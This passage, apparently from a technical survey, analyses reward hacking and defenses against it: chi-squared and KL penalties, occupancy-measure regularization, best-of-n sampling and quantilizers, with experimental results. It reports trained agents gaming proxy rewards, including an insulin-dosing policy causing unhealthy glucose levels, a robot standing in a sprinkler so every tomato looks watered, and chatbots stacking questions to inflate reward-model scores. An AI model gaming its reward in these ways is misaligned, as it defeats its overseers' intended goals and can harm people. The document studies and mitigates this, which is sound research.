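This bound is never lower than the first, but the two are positive for exactly the same policies. Let ρ = G_U/√χ², the correlation between the density ratio and the proxy reward under the base policy. Both bounds are positive when ρ² + r² exceeds 1. If r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, is 0.5, then ρ must exceed 0.87 for the bounds to be positive.

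A policy has ρ = 1 if its density ratio increases linearly with U. For a one-step choice, a chi-squared penalty produces such a policy if it is strong enough to keep every output's probability above zero. The policy's true gain is then exactly r√χ² for any true reward with correlation r. The bound of Liu and colleagues gives this value, while Theorem 5.1 gives about half of it when r is small.

### When the bound cannot promise an improvement

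An agent may be unable to change the density ratio in this way, because it controls only some of what happens. The table adapts an example from Laidlaw and colleagues' proof of Lemma A.3. The agent faces situation 1 two-thirds of the time and situation 2 otherwise, whatever it does. In situation 1, the base policy picks actions A and B equally often.

| | Situation 1, action A | Situation 1, action B | Situation 2 |
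|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under the base policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| True reward, first possibility | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| True reward, second possibility | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both possible true rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. Always choosing A raises the average proxy reward by 1/3. It raises the true reward by 2/3 in the first case but lowers it by 1/3 in the second. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the correlation alone, so the safe choice is to keep the base policy, and maximizing the bound leads to the same choice. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are environments where a better policy exists but the bound is never positive, and others where maximizing the bound finds the policy with the most true reward.

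Maximizing the bound is the same as maximizing the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_U √(1 − r²) and σ_U is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Unlike the (β/2)χ² penalty of earlier sections, this one uses the square root of χ². At any given policy, it has the same gradient as a chi-squared penalty with β = λ/√χ², so it weakens relative to a fixed-β penalty as the policy moves away from the base policy.

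The guarantee allows only moderate optimization. For a one-step choice with a Gaussian proxy and r = 0.5, the best policy drops the lowest-scoring 16% of outputs and has a proxy gain of 0.78 standard deviations. At r = 0.9, the proxy gain is 1.5. If the error is Gaussian and independent of quality, the policy at r = 0.5 has a true gain of 0.39 standard deviations. Theorem 5.1 guarantees a gain of at least 0.17, and the bound of Liu and colleagues guarantees at least 0.22.

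### Why a penalty on actions can fail

A penalty on actions compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state the agent reaches and averages the divergence over time. Small changes in behavior can still add up to a very different outcome. In the glucose simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy reward included a cost for insulin, so the policy learned to give slightly less at each dose. The accumulated shortfall led to unhealthy glucose levels.

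Their proof that action penalties cannot guarantee an improvement uses an agent that starts in a good state and can slip permanently into a bad one. Suppose the base policy slips once in 1,000 steps, a new policy slips twice, and γ is 0.999. The new policy spends about two-thirds of its discounted time in the bad state, compared with half for the base policy. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is never more than 0.0004 nats per step, and it shrinks towards zero if the slip probabilities and 1 − γ shrink in proportion. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures on these two states stays near 0.11. In the full construction, the proxy rewards the bad state and penalizes the good one, but it agrees with the true reward in two other states that the agent cannot influence, which makes the overall correlation positive.

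A strong enough penalty on the agent's entire history would also rule out this policy, because occupancy measures cannot diverge more than histories do. But the chi-squared divergence between histories compounds with each step, as it does for long responses. If an agent faces the same state 1,000 times and each choice has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the divergence between histories is about 21,000, while the divergence between occupancy measures is only 0.01. A penalty on the occupancy measure therefore allows an agent to make the same small change many times, as long as the change doesn't lead it into unusual states.

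### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

An agent's designer usually cannot calculate an occupancy measure, because it depends on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues instead estimate the density ratio w in their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). They train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the current policy's state–action pairs from the base policy's. The discriminator gives each pair a score d, and is trained to minimize the average of log(1 + exp(−d)) over the current policy's pairs plus the average of log(1 + exp(d)) over the base policy's. If a pair has probability p under the current policy and q under the base policy, the best score satisfies exp(d) = p/q, so d estimates log w.

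In each round, ORPO collects experience from both policies, updates the discriminator, and estimates χ² as the current policy's average of exp(d) − 1. It then trains the agent with PPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm as in the film-review experiment, on the altered reward

U − (λ/√χ²) exp(d).

This lowers the reward of a pair in proportion to how much more common the policy has made it. For a KL penalty, the altered reward is U − λd.

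Large density ratios made training unstable. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore capped the term subtracted from the reward and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². The theorem doesn't cover a capped penalty, which a large enough error can outweigh. In the pandemic simulation, the cap was 0.1, just above the proxy's standard deviation of 0.08. Results changed little when the caps were ten times larger or smaller, but training crashed without any cap.

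In the glucose simulation, the discriminator's scores closely matched the exact log ratios. In other environments, however, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO still visited pairs that the base policy rarely or never reached. They attribute this to giving the discriminator too few updates per round. With more updates, the policies spent much less time on such pairs.

### Results in five environments

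Besides the traffic and glucose simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues used three others:

- a pandemic simulation, where the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs;
- a small gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered;
- a chatbot trained on a learned reward, described below.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

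| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
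| KL on state–action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state–action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy reward in every environment. With a chi-squared penalty on state–action occupancy, it closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic, 86% in glucose control, and only 11% in the pandemic simulation. In the gridworld, it did better than the policy trained on the true reward, so that policy's result isn't a strict upper limit.

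We can separate the two changes by comparing only the penalties on actions with those on state–action occupancy. The next table gives the average improvement from each change.

| | From actions to state–action occupancy | From KL to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pandemic | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Glucose | 25.9 | −0.05 |
| Gridworld | 1.73 | 1.11 |

Moving the penalty from actions to occupancy measures had a larger effect than switching from KL to chi-squared in all four environments. In glucose control, a penalty on actions didn't improve on the base policy, while a penalty on state–action occupancy worked well with either divergence. With the occupancy penalty, chi-squared beat KL by 1.3, which is small compared with the effect of occupancy but larger than the standard deviations between seeds (0.6 for chi-squared and 0.5 for KL).

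Chi-squared's advantage over KL appeared almost entirely when the penalty was on occupancy; on actions, it did slightly worse than KL in three of the four environments. Even on occupancy, KL gave the best pandemic result, using state occupancy, and chi-squared on state occupancy hardly improved traffic. The KL result in that traffic comparison was unreliable because some runs still hacked the proxy, giving a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds.

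### The choice of coefficient

Each result uses the penalty coefficient λ that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally cannot measure. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven coefficients for chi-squared and 13 or 14 for KL, so this selection did not favor chi-squared, but it makes every penalty look safer than it would be in practice. In the paper's full results for glucose control, chi-squared on state–action occupancy scored −47.5 at λ = 0.01, but −93.3 at 0.0025 and −113.3 at 0.05, both worse than the base policy's −72.6. The failure at 0.05 is surprising because a stronger penalty should keep the agent closer to the base policy. It suggests a problem with training or with the divergence estimate.

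In each of the four environments, the best chi-squared coefficient for the best occupancy measure was a fifth of σ_U. According to the theorem, this is the right coefficient for a correlation of 0.98. A fifth of σ_U might be a reasonable first guess elsewhere, but it was chosen here using the true reward, so only tests in new environments could confirm that.

### The chatbot experiment

In the chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with eight billion as the true reward. The policy was a fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Training treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. This makes a penalty on actions identical to one on occupancy, so the experiment compares only the divergences.

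| | True reward | Median win rate | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 52.8% | 52.0–54.0% |
| KL | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 51.5% | 11.9–53.8% |
| Base policy | 16.37 | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 | – | – |

The win rates are against the base policy, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The difference in true reward is about one standard error, so it isn't clear evidence that chi-squared gives higher reward. Stability is the better argument for chi-squared. One of the five KL runs lost 88% of its comparisons, while all five chi-squared runs won slightly more than half.

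Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of coefficients than KL. It achieved higher true reward than the base policy at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range. KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. This fits the Gaussian calculation, where the proxy gain depended much less on β under chi-squared than under KL.

The "true" reward may not reflect the failure of the failed run. The five runs had a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can have scored below about 16.0. If the same runs produced the win rates, the eight-billion-parameter model gave the failed run almost as high a reward as the base policy, although GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the base policy's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on the larger model because they found that a policy could hack it too.

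The penalties in this experiment may also not act as the divergences they are named after. Laidlaw and colleagues added λ(log w + 1/w − 1) to the training loss for KL and λ(w + 1/w − 2) for chi-squared. Averaged over the policy's own responses, these formulas equal λ times the two divergences. But training uses the gradient of the loss on responses already sampled, which omits how a change in the policy affects which responses it will sample. For fresh samples, the average gradient of the first formula is that of λ times forward KL, and the average gradient of the second is that of (λ/2) times chi-squared plus λ times forward KL.

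If the code matched the description, the experiment compared forward KL with a mix of forward KL and chi-squared. The failed run could then be explained by the fact that forward KL only weakly penalizes a policy for favoring rare, high-scoring responses, and the result may not apply to the usual KL penalty.

### Later tests

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in the same five environments, with an algorithm that trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed r. Their policies had similar true rewards to ORPO's and better worst-case rewards, as expected since the algorithm maximizes the worst case. In traffic and pandemic control, they also drew 1,000 random true rewards for each of several correlations with the proxy. Both methods did better than the base policy on average, and the new algorithm did best over a wide range of correlations. They chose r using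 the worst-case reward, so their method, unlike ORPO, doesn't need the true reward to set its coefficient.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report a less favorable result for ORPO in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, which proposes a different defense. In four gridworlds, they trained a safe policy, a policy that hacks the proxy, and a policy that maximizes the true reward. Using the safe policy as the base, they then checked whether any λ makes the true-reward policy score highest of the three under ORPO's objective.

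Such a λ may not exist. Suppose the good policy has a proxy gain of 3 at a divergence of 1.5, and the hacking policy has a gain of 10 at a divergence of 2. The good policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 3/1.5 = 2, but it beats the hacking one only if λ is above 7/0.5 = 14. The table gives the share of ten seeds in which a suitable λ existed. Each policy picked actions either by a softmax, which favors actions with higher estimated value, or by taking the best action except for a random choice 5% of the time. As in ORPO, the chi-squared penalty uses the square root of the divergence.

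| Action choice | Divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | Chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable λ existed in 23 of 80 cases for chi-squared and 19 of 80 for KL, so the choice of divergence made little difference. The test is strict because it requires the objective to prefer the policy with the most true reward. A policy between the safe and best ones could still improve on the safe one without hacking, but Opryshko and colleagues compared only three fixed policies and trained none with ORPO.

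The tomato results also seem to conflict with ORPO's success in a similar gridworld. One likely reason is that the base policies differed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added 10% random actions, so it was close to the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues trained their safe policy in a version of the environment without the hack, and it carried over imperfectly to the full version.

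### Agents that hold conversations and use tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge once developers train language models in multi-turn conversations or with tools. The follow-up tests above do not include such agents, but other work suggests that they need some protection against reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot in conversations with a simulated user, scoring every reply with a reward model. The chatbot learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as stacking several questions in one reply, even though the longer context could have helped the reward model detect repeated tricks.

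A conversation also changes the states an agent encounters. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) shows that when developers train on fixed logs of past conversations, the new policy's deviations compound over turns and take it away from the logged contexts. Training with a simulated user avoids this, but errors in the simulator then accumulate quadratically. An estimate of the occupancy measure would have the same problem, because the measure depends on how users respond.

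The benefit of an occupancy penalty also depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, an agent can reach it in only one way, and its density ratio is the product of the ratios of all the agent's tokens so far. For KL, the divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token, so penalizing occupancy instead of actions makes no difference. For chi-squared, the divergence grows exponentially with length. If the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 at each token and every position has equal weight, the divergence between occupancy measures over 1,000 tokens is about 2,100.

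A developer could avoid this growth by describing the state more briefly, for instance as the list of files a coding agent has changed. The theorem would then hold only for rewards that depend on that description, and the penalty would not detect errors in anything it omits. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses such a compact description for single responses. It penalizes a response by how many standard deviations its representation inside the reward model lies from those of the base policy's responses. This penalty is not a chi-squared divergence, and Theorem 5.1 does not apply to it, but a discriminator could estimate an occupancy ratio from the same representation.

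## Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs. Both methods cap the ratio of the new policy's density to the base policy's, at n for best-of-n and at 1/q for a quantilizer. This cap keeps the new policy's average error finite whenever the base policy's is, even if the error has infinite variance and a chi-squared penalty would fail. But the cap doesn't guarantee a true gain. When the error is heavy-tailed, the true gain from best-of-n rises with n at first and then falls back to zero.

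### The density ratio of best-of-n

Suppose that ties in proxy reward are negligible, and let F be an output's rank, meaning the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. Best-of-n returns a given output y if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 score lower. Any of the n draws can be the one that produces it, so its new probability is n × π₀(y) × F^(n−1), and its density ratio is

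w = nF^(n−1).

The highest-ranked outputs become almost n times as common. Under the base policy, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so averages over outputs turn into integrals over F. These give

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n and χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1,

or about log n − 1 and n/2 when n is large. Mroueh gives the corresponding formula for any f-divergence. Neither divergence depends on the length of the outputs or the scale of the reward, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Raising every score to the eighth power, as Zhang and colleagues did in their training experiments, would not change which output it returns.

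The formulas assume a continuous reward. For a discrete set of outputs, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL divergence can be far below the formula's value when n is large relative to the number of outputs. If the base policy has two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

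Best-of-n limits the effect of a rare, large error. In the earlier example with an error of 100 on one output in a million, best-of-3 has about the same true gain (0.85) and KL divergence (0.43 nats) as the chi-squared policy at β = 1, but it produces the faulty output only three times in a million, compared with 100 times in a million for the chi-squared policy. A larger error would not raise the best-of-3 rate, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs and the faulty output already ranks first.

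### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the base distribution might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer's density ratio is 1/q for the top fraction q and zero elsewhere, so its KL divergence is log(1/q) and its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1.

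Best-of-n is a quantilizer with a random q. Given the score of the second-best of the n draws, the best draw is a random sample from the base outputs that score higher. The share of base outputs that score higher is q, which averages 2/(n + 1).

Taylor showed that no policy with the same cap on the density ratio gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer, and Ryan Carey's post *when to use quantilization* restates the result. Any other policy gives some high-scoring output less probability than the cap allows, so it could get more reward by moving probability there from a lower-scoring output. The table compares best-of-n with a quantilizer at q = 1/n, for a Gaussian proxy reward with standard deviation 1.

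| Cap on w | KL, best-of-n | KL, quantilizer | χ², best-of-n | χ², quantilizer | Proxy gain, best-of-n | Proxy gain, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 9 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 49 | 99 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 499 | 999 | 3.24 | 3.37 |

The quantilizer has a higher proxy gain than best-of-n at each cap but moves further from the base policy. In all three rows, best-of-n gets 92% to 94% of the highest proxy gain possible at the same KL divergence. However, reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats with best-of-n takes about 60,000 draws per prompt.

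Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a quantilizer is also the best policy under a particular f-divergence penalty. For a cap M, their divergence is the average of max(0, w − M) over the base policy, where w is the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. Raising an output's probability therefore adds no penalty until w reaches M. They assume rewards between 0 and R and set the penalty coefficient to R, so each unit of probability above the cap adds a penalty of R, which is at least as large as any reward it could add. The best policy therefore gives the highest-reward outputs M times their base probability until no probability is left, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

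This penalty grows only linearly beyond M, so if rewards were unbounded it would fail, just as total variation does. Sriraman and Block avoid this problem by enforcing the cap directly. They draw N samples and pick one at random from the N/M with the highest scores.

### What a cap guarantees

If w never exceeds M, then for any reward error X,

E_π[|X|] = E₀[w|X|] ≤ M × E₀[|X|].

This bound is finite whenever the error has a finite mean. A Pareto error with tail index α = 1.5 has a mean of 3, so best-of-100 cannot have an average error above 300, even though a chi-squared penalty fails for this error. If best-of-100 ranked outputs by error alone, its average error would be about 58.

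Sriraman and Block apply the same argument to the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. When one output of each pair comes from best-of-n instead of the base policy, that share grows by a factor of at most n. This holds even if the error in the reward model's scores has an infinite mean, because the share depends only on the order of the scores.

Taylor's original guarantee concerns costs that the designer left out of the utility function. If those costs are never negative, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1. A policy that exceeds the cap on any action has a weaker guarantee, since all of the cost might fall on that action. The cap also helps with an old objection to agents that settle for a good enough result, that building a maximizer is a good way to get one. A quantilizer delegates to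 a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on which errors are possible. It assumes that the signed average error under the base policy, E₀[X], is at most k. If the proxy never underrates an output, the quantilizer's average error is at most k/q. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, positive and negative errors can cancel in the base average, but selecting for high scores keeps the positive ones, so only the base policy itself has a guarantee. The bound on |X| above avoids this problem, but it requires a limit on the average size of the errors, which is harder to know.

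Even then, a finite bound may be too loose to guarantee any true gain. Suppose the proxy reward is standard Gaussian and the error has mean zero and mean absolute value 0.05. A quantilizer with q = 10% has a proxy gain of 1.75 and an average error of at most 0.5, so its true gain is at least 1.25. With q = 1%, the proxy gain is 2.67 but the error bound is 5, so the bound no longer guarantees a true gain.

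Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The proxy rewards were deliberately flawed. For example, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, although its true task was to stay up and move ahead. Reinforcement learning on the proxy led to high scores but low true reward in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But only the hopping robot's quantilizer, at q = 0.01, did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer has about 38 demonstrations to learn from for the hopping robot and about four for pinball.

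*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers as a safety measure because they would reduce performance too much. The loss depends on how often the base policy already produces excellent outputs, as it does with the chi-squared limit on whole responses.

Quantilizing each step of a long task instead of the whole task would raise the overall cap but weaken the guarantee. With q = 0.1 at each of 10 steps, a harmful sequence could become 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

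### The rise and fall of true gain

If the error has a Pareto tail with index α, the largest error among n draws is typically near the level x that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. Solving x^(−α) = 1/n gives x = n^(1/α), so the average proxy reward grows like n^(1/α).

As n grows, best-of-n samples from an ever smaller top fraction of outputs, so if the error is independent of quality, true reward returns to its base level, as in Kwa and colleagues' threshold result. With a standard normal V and a Pareto error with α = 3, increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the average proxy reward from about 14 to 135, while the true gain falls from about 0.37 to 0.036.

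A simpler example shows both the rise and the fall. Let V be standard normal, and let one output in 1,000, regardless of its quality, have an error so large and variable that V no longer affects the choice among such outputs. If none of the n draws is faulty, best-of-n returns the one with the highest V. If at least one is faulty, it returns a faulty output whose V averages zero. The true gain is therefore

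0.999ⁿ × (the average maximum of n standard normal draws).

| n | Chance of drawing a faulty output | Average highest V among n draws | True gain, best-of-n | True gain, quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.54 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.51 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 3.85 | 0 | 0 |

The best n is about 130, well below the average of 1,000 draws needed to find a faulty output. The cap of 10,000 in the last row does not protect against faulty outputs, because raising their share from 0.1% to almost 100% requires multiplying their probability by only 1,000. If faulty outputs were worse than average, with a mean V of −3, the true gain at n = 10,000 would be about −3 instead of zero.

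The quantilizer loses its gain abruptly, and at q = 0.1% its top fraction consists entirely of faulty outputs. But its cap doesn't have to grow with the number of samples, so a developer who draws 10,000 outputs and picks at random from the top 100 keeps a true gain of about 2.4. Sriraman and Block prove that their version's win rate doesn't deteriorate as the number of samples grows. They still expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant method where this property isn't needed, since both methods have one parameter to tune.

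*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise and fall in language models. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy improved and then declined as best-of-n drew more samples, while the proxy reward kept rising. The paper also proves regret bounds for best-of-n and proposes a chi-squared replacement.

### Choosing n

A developer with true scores for a sample of outputs can work out the best n without running best-of-n at every candidate value. Let v(F) be the average true reward of outputs with rank F. The average true reward under best-of-n is the integral of v(F) × nF^(n−1), and setting its derivative to zero gives the condition

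∫ v(F) (1 + n log F) F^(n−1) dF = 0.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that solves this equation using pairs of proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every sample. Calibration needs many true scores when the best n is large, because best-of-1,000, for example, depends mostly on the top few outputs in every thousand.

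Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, as n grows, true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 30th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Its average under best-of-n is 0.57 at n = 2, 0.16 at n = 15, 0.68 at n = 200 and 0.14 at n = 2,000. The theorem holds when true reward rises and then falls with proxy-reward rank, as is usually assumed in overoptimization. In other cases, the equation HedgeTune solves can have several solutions, and HedgeTune could return a local maximum or even a minimum.

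### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 it returns a random draw, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, it approaches exponential tilting with β = 1/λ. The cap of n still applies, because the method can only return an output it has drawn.

Softening based on raw scores does little against large errors. At λ = 1, an error of 100 multiplies an output's weight by about 10⁴³. HedgeTune solves this by replacing scores with ranks between 0 and 1. With ranks, the density ratio is at most about λ when n is much larger than λ, so extra samples do no harm. In the example with one faulty output in 1,000, drawing 10,000 outputs with λ = 100 would give about the same true gain as best-of-100.

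In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made true reward fall as proxy reward rose among the top-scoring responses. When they did this to the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. Where best-of-n overoptimized, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the peak true reward without the decline. However, they chose λ using the true reward, and ordinary best-of-n is the limit of soft best-of-n as λ grows, so soft best-of-n could hardly do worse at the same n. A developer who can measure true reward could also use a smaller n instead.

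Results for robots are weaker. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection among 75 candidate actions for models that control robots from images and instructions. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better values of λ added 8 to 9 percentage points, but most of that gain disappeared when λ was very small. No single value of λ was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error.

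Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of outputs, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. Its density ratio is (μF + 1) exp(μ(F − 1)), which is at most μ + 1, the average number of draws. If the proxy reward is the rank, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. Ordinary best-of-n is within 0.03 nats, so the main advantage of best-of-Poisson is that the average number of draws doesn't have to be a whole number.

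Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adapt the selection rule to each prompt. If few samples score near the maximum proxy reward, they weight samples almost exponentially in reward, and if many do, almost linearly. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but their rewards are bounded, so the term does not refer to Pareto-type errors. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 samples, true reward under ordinary and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while Best-of-Tails reached high true reward without the decline.

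The method uses only proxy scores, so it cannot distinguish a prompt with many good answers from one with many overrated answers. Its linear weights also have no cutoff, which limits how strongly they can favor high-scoring outputs. If the average score is half the maximum, no output can become more than twice as common, however many samples the method draws.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds information that the scores don't contain. The method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. At selection time, it lowers the scores of responses whose features the network predicts poorly. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew, while accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. This approach can work only if faulty outputs look different from good ones, which neither the cap nor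 soft selection requires.

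## Chi-squared regularization at inference time

A developer can sample from the chi-squared optimum without training a policy by drawing responses from the base policy and accepting each one with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a cutoff. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues call this method InferenceTimePessimism and prove that its guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible for a given reward-model error. Drawing more samples never weakens the guarantee, whereas it can make best-of-n worse. In their experiments, the method helped mainly with weak reward models. With strong ones, best-of-n usually did about as well or better.

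### How well any method can do

Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given and consider one prompt at a time. A method draws n responses from the base policy, scores them, and returns one. The proxy reward U and the true reward V both lie between 0 and R, and the reward model's error is

ε² = E₀[(U − V)²].

A method's *regret* is the average true reward of a comparison policy minus the method's average true reward. The comparison policy's coverage, C, is its average density ratio.

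In the χPO theorem, ε measures only the error from having too few comparisons. Here it covers the whole gap between proxy and true reward, including any bias towards long answers, so the theory applies to more kinds of error. But nobody can compute ε without true rewards.

An example with R = 1 shows why some regret is unavoidable. Two responses each have base probability 1/C, and the reward model scores both at 1/2. The true reward is 1/2 + δ for one and 1/2 − δ for the other. All other responses have true reward 0 and are scored correctly. The mean squared error is 2δ²/C, so a root mean squared error of ε gives δ = ε√(C/2). No method can tell which of the two responses is better, so in one of the two cases any method's average true reward is at most 1/2 and its regret is at least δ, or about 0.7 ε√C.

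Proposition 2.3 extends this to any base policy. For every method, and every C from 16 up to the largest coverage the base policy allows, there is a problem with error at most ε and a comparison policy with coverage at most C where the regret is at least

¼ √(Cε²).

The proof uses a reward model that gives every response the same score, and a true reward that depends on the method's own coverage. If that coverage is above C/8, the true reward favors the base policy over the method's choices. If it is lower, the true reward favors a comparison policy that is further from the base policy. These true rewards can fall outside the assumed range, but in the two-response example they stay within it if δ is at most 1/2.

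### The guarantee for best-of-n

Theorem 3.1 states that once n exceeds a multiple of C log(R/ε), the regret of best-of-n is at most of order

RC log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The part that shrinks with n comes from not drawing a good enough response. The proof bounds it by comparing best-of-n with a procedure that uses the same n draws to imitate the comparison policy. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring draw, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the imitation's. The part that grows with n comes from reward errors. Best-of-n has a density ratio of at most n, so its coverage is also at most n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error to ε√n.

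Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best n is about (RC/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret bound of about (RCε²)^(1/3). Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of ten therefore reduces this bound by a factor of only 4.6, while the lower bound falls by a factor of ten.

The gap is real, because Theorem 3.2 shows that for every n there is a problem with modest coverage where best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3). For every n there is also a problem where the regret is of order ε√n. Both results choose the problem after fixing n, so they show that no n calculated from ε and C alone is good enough for every problem. A developer who tunes n on the actual task might still do as well as any method can.

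Best-of-n also has a better guarantee when the comparison policy's largest density ratio is small. With a suitable n, best-of-n's regret is at most ε times the square root of that ratio, up to a logarithmic factor. If answers are either right or wrong, the policy that keeps only correct answers multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so its largest ratio equals its coverage and best-of-n is nearly optimal.

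The largest density ratio and the coverage can differ greatly when rewards are graded. In a construction from the paper's proofs, response i has base probability 3/4^i. The comparison policy gives it probability 1/2^i up to some limit, and the density ratio is constant beyond that limit. With the limit at i = 20, the largest density ratio is about a million, but the coverage is only 7.7.

### How InferenceTimePessimism works

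The algorithm samples from the chi-squared optimum derived earlier, w = max(0, U − c)/β, with the same β. It has three steps:

1. Draw n responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, U − c) over these responses equals β.
3. Go through a second set of n responses and accept each with probability (U − c)/(R − c), or zero if its score is below c. Return the first one accepted.

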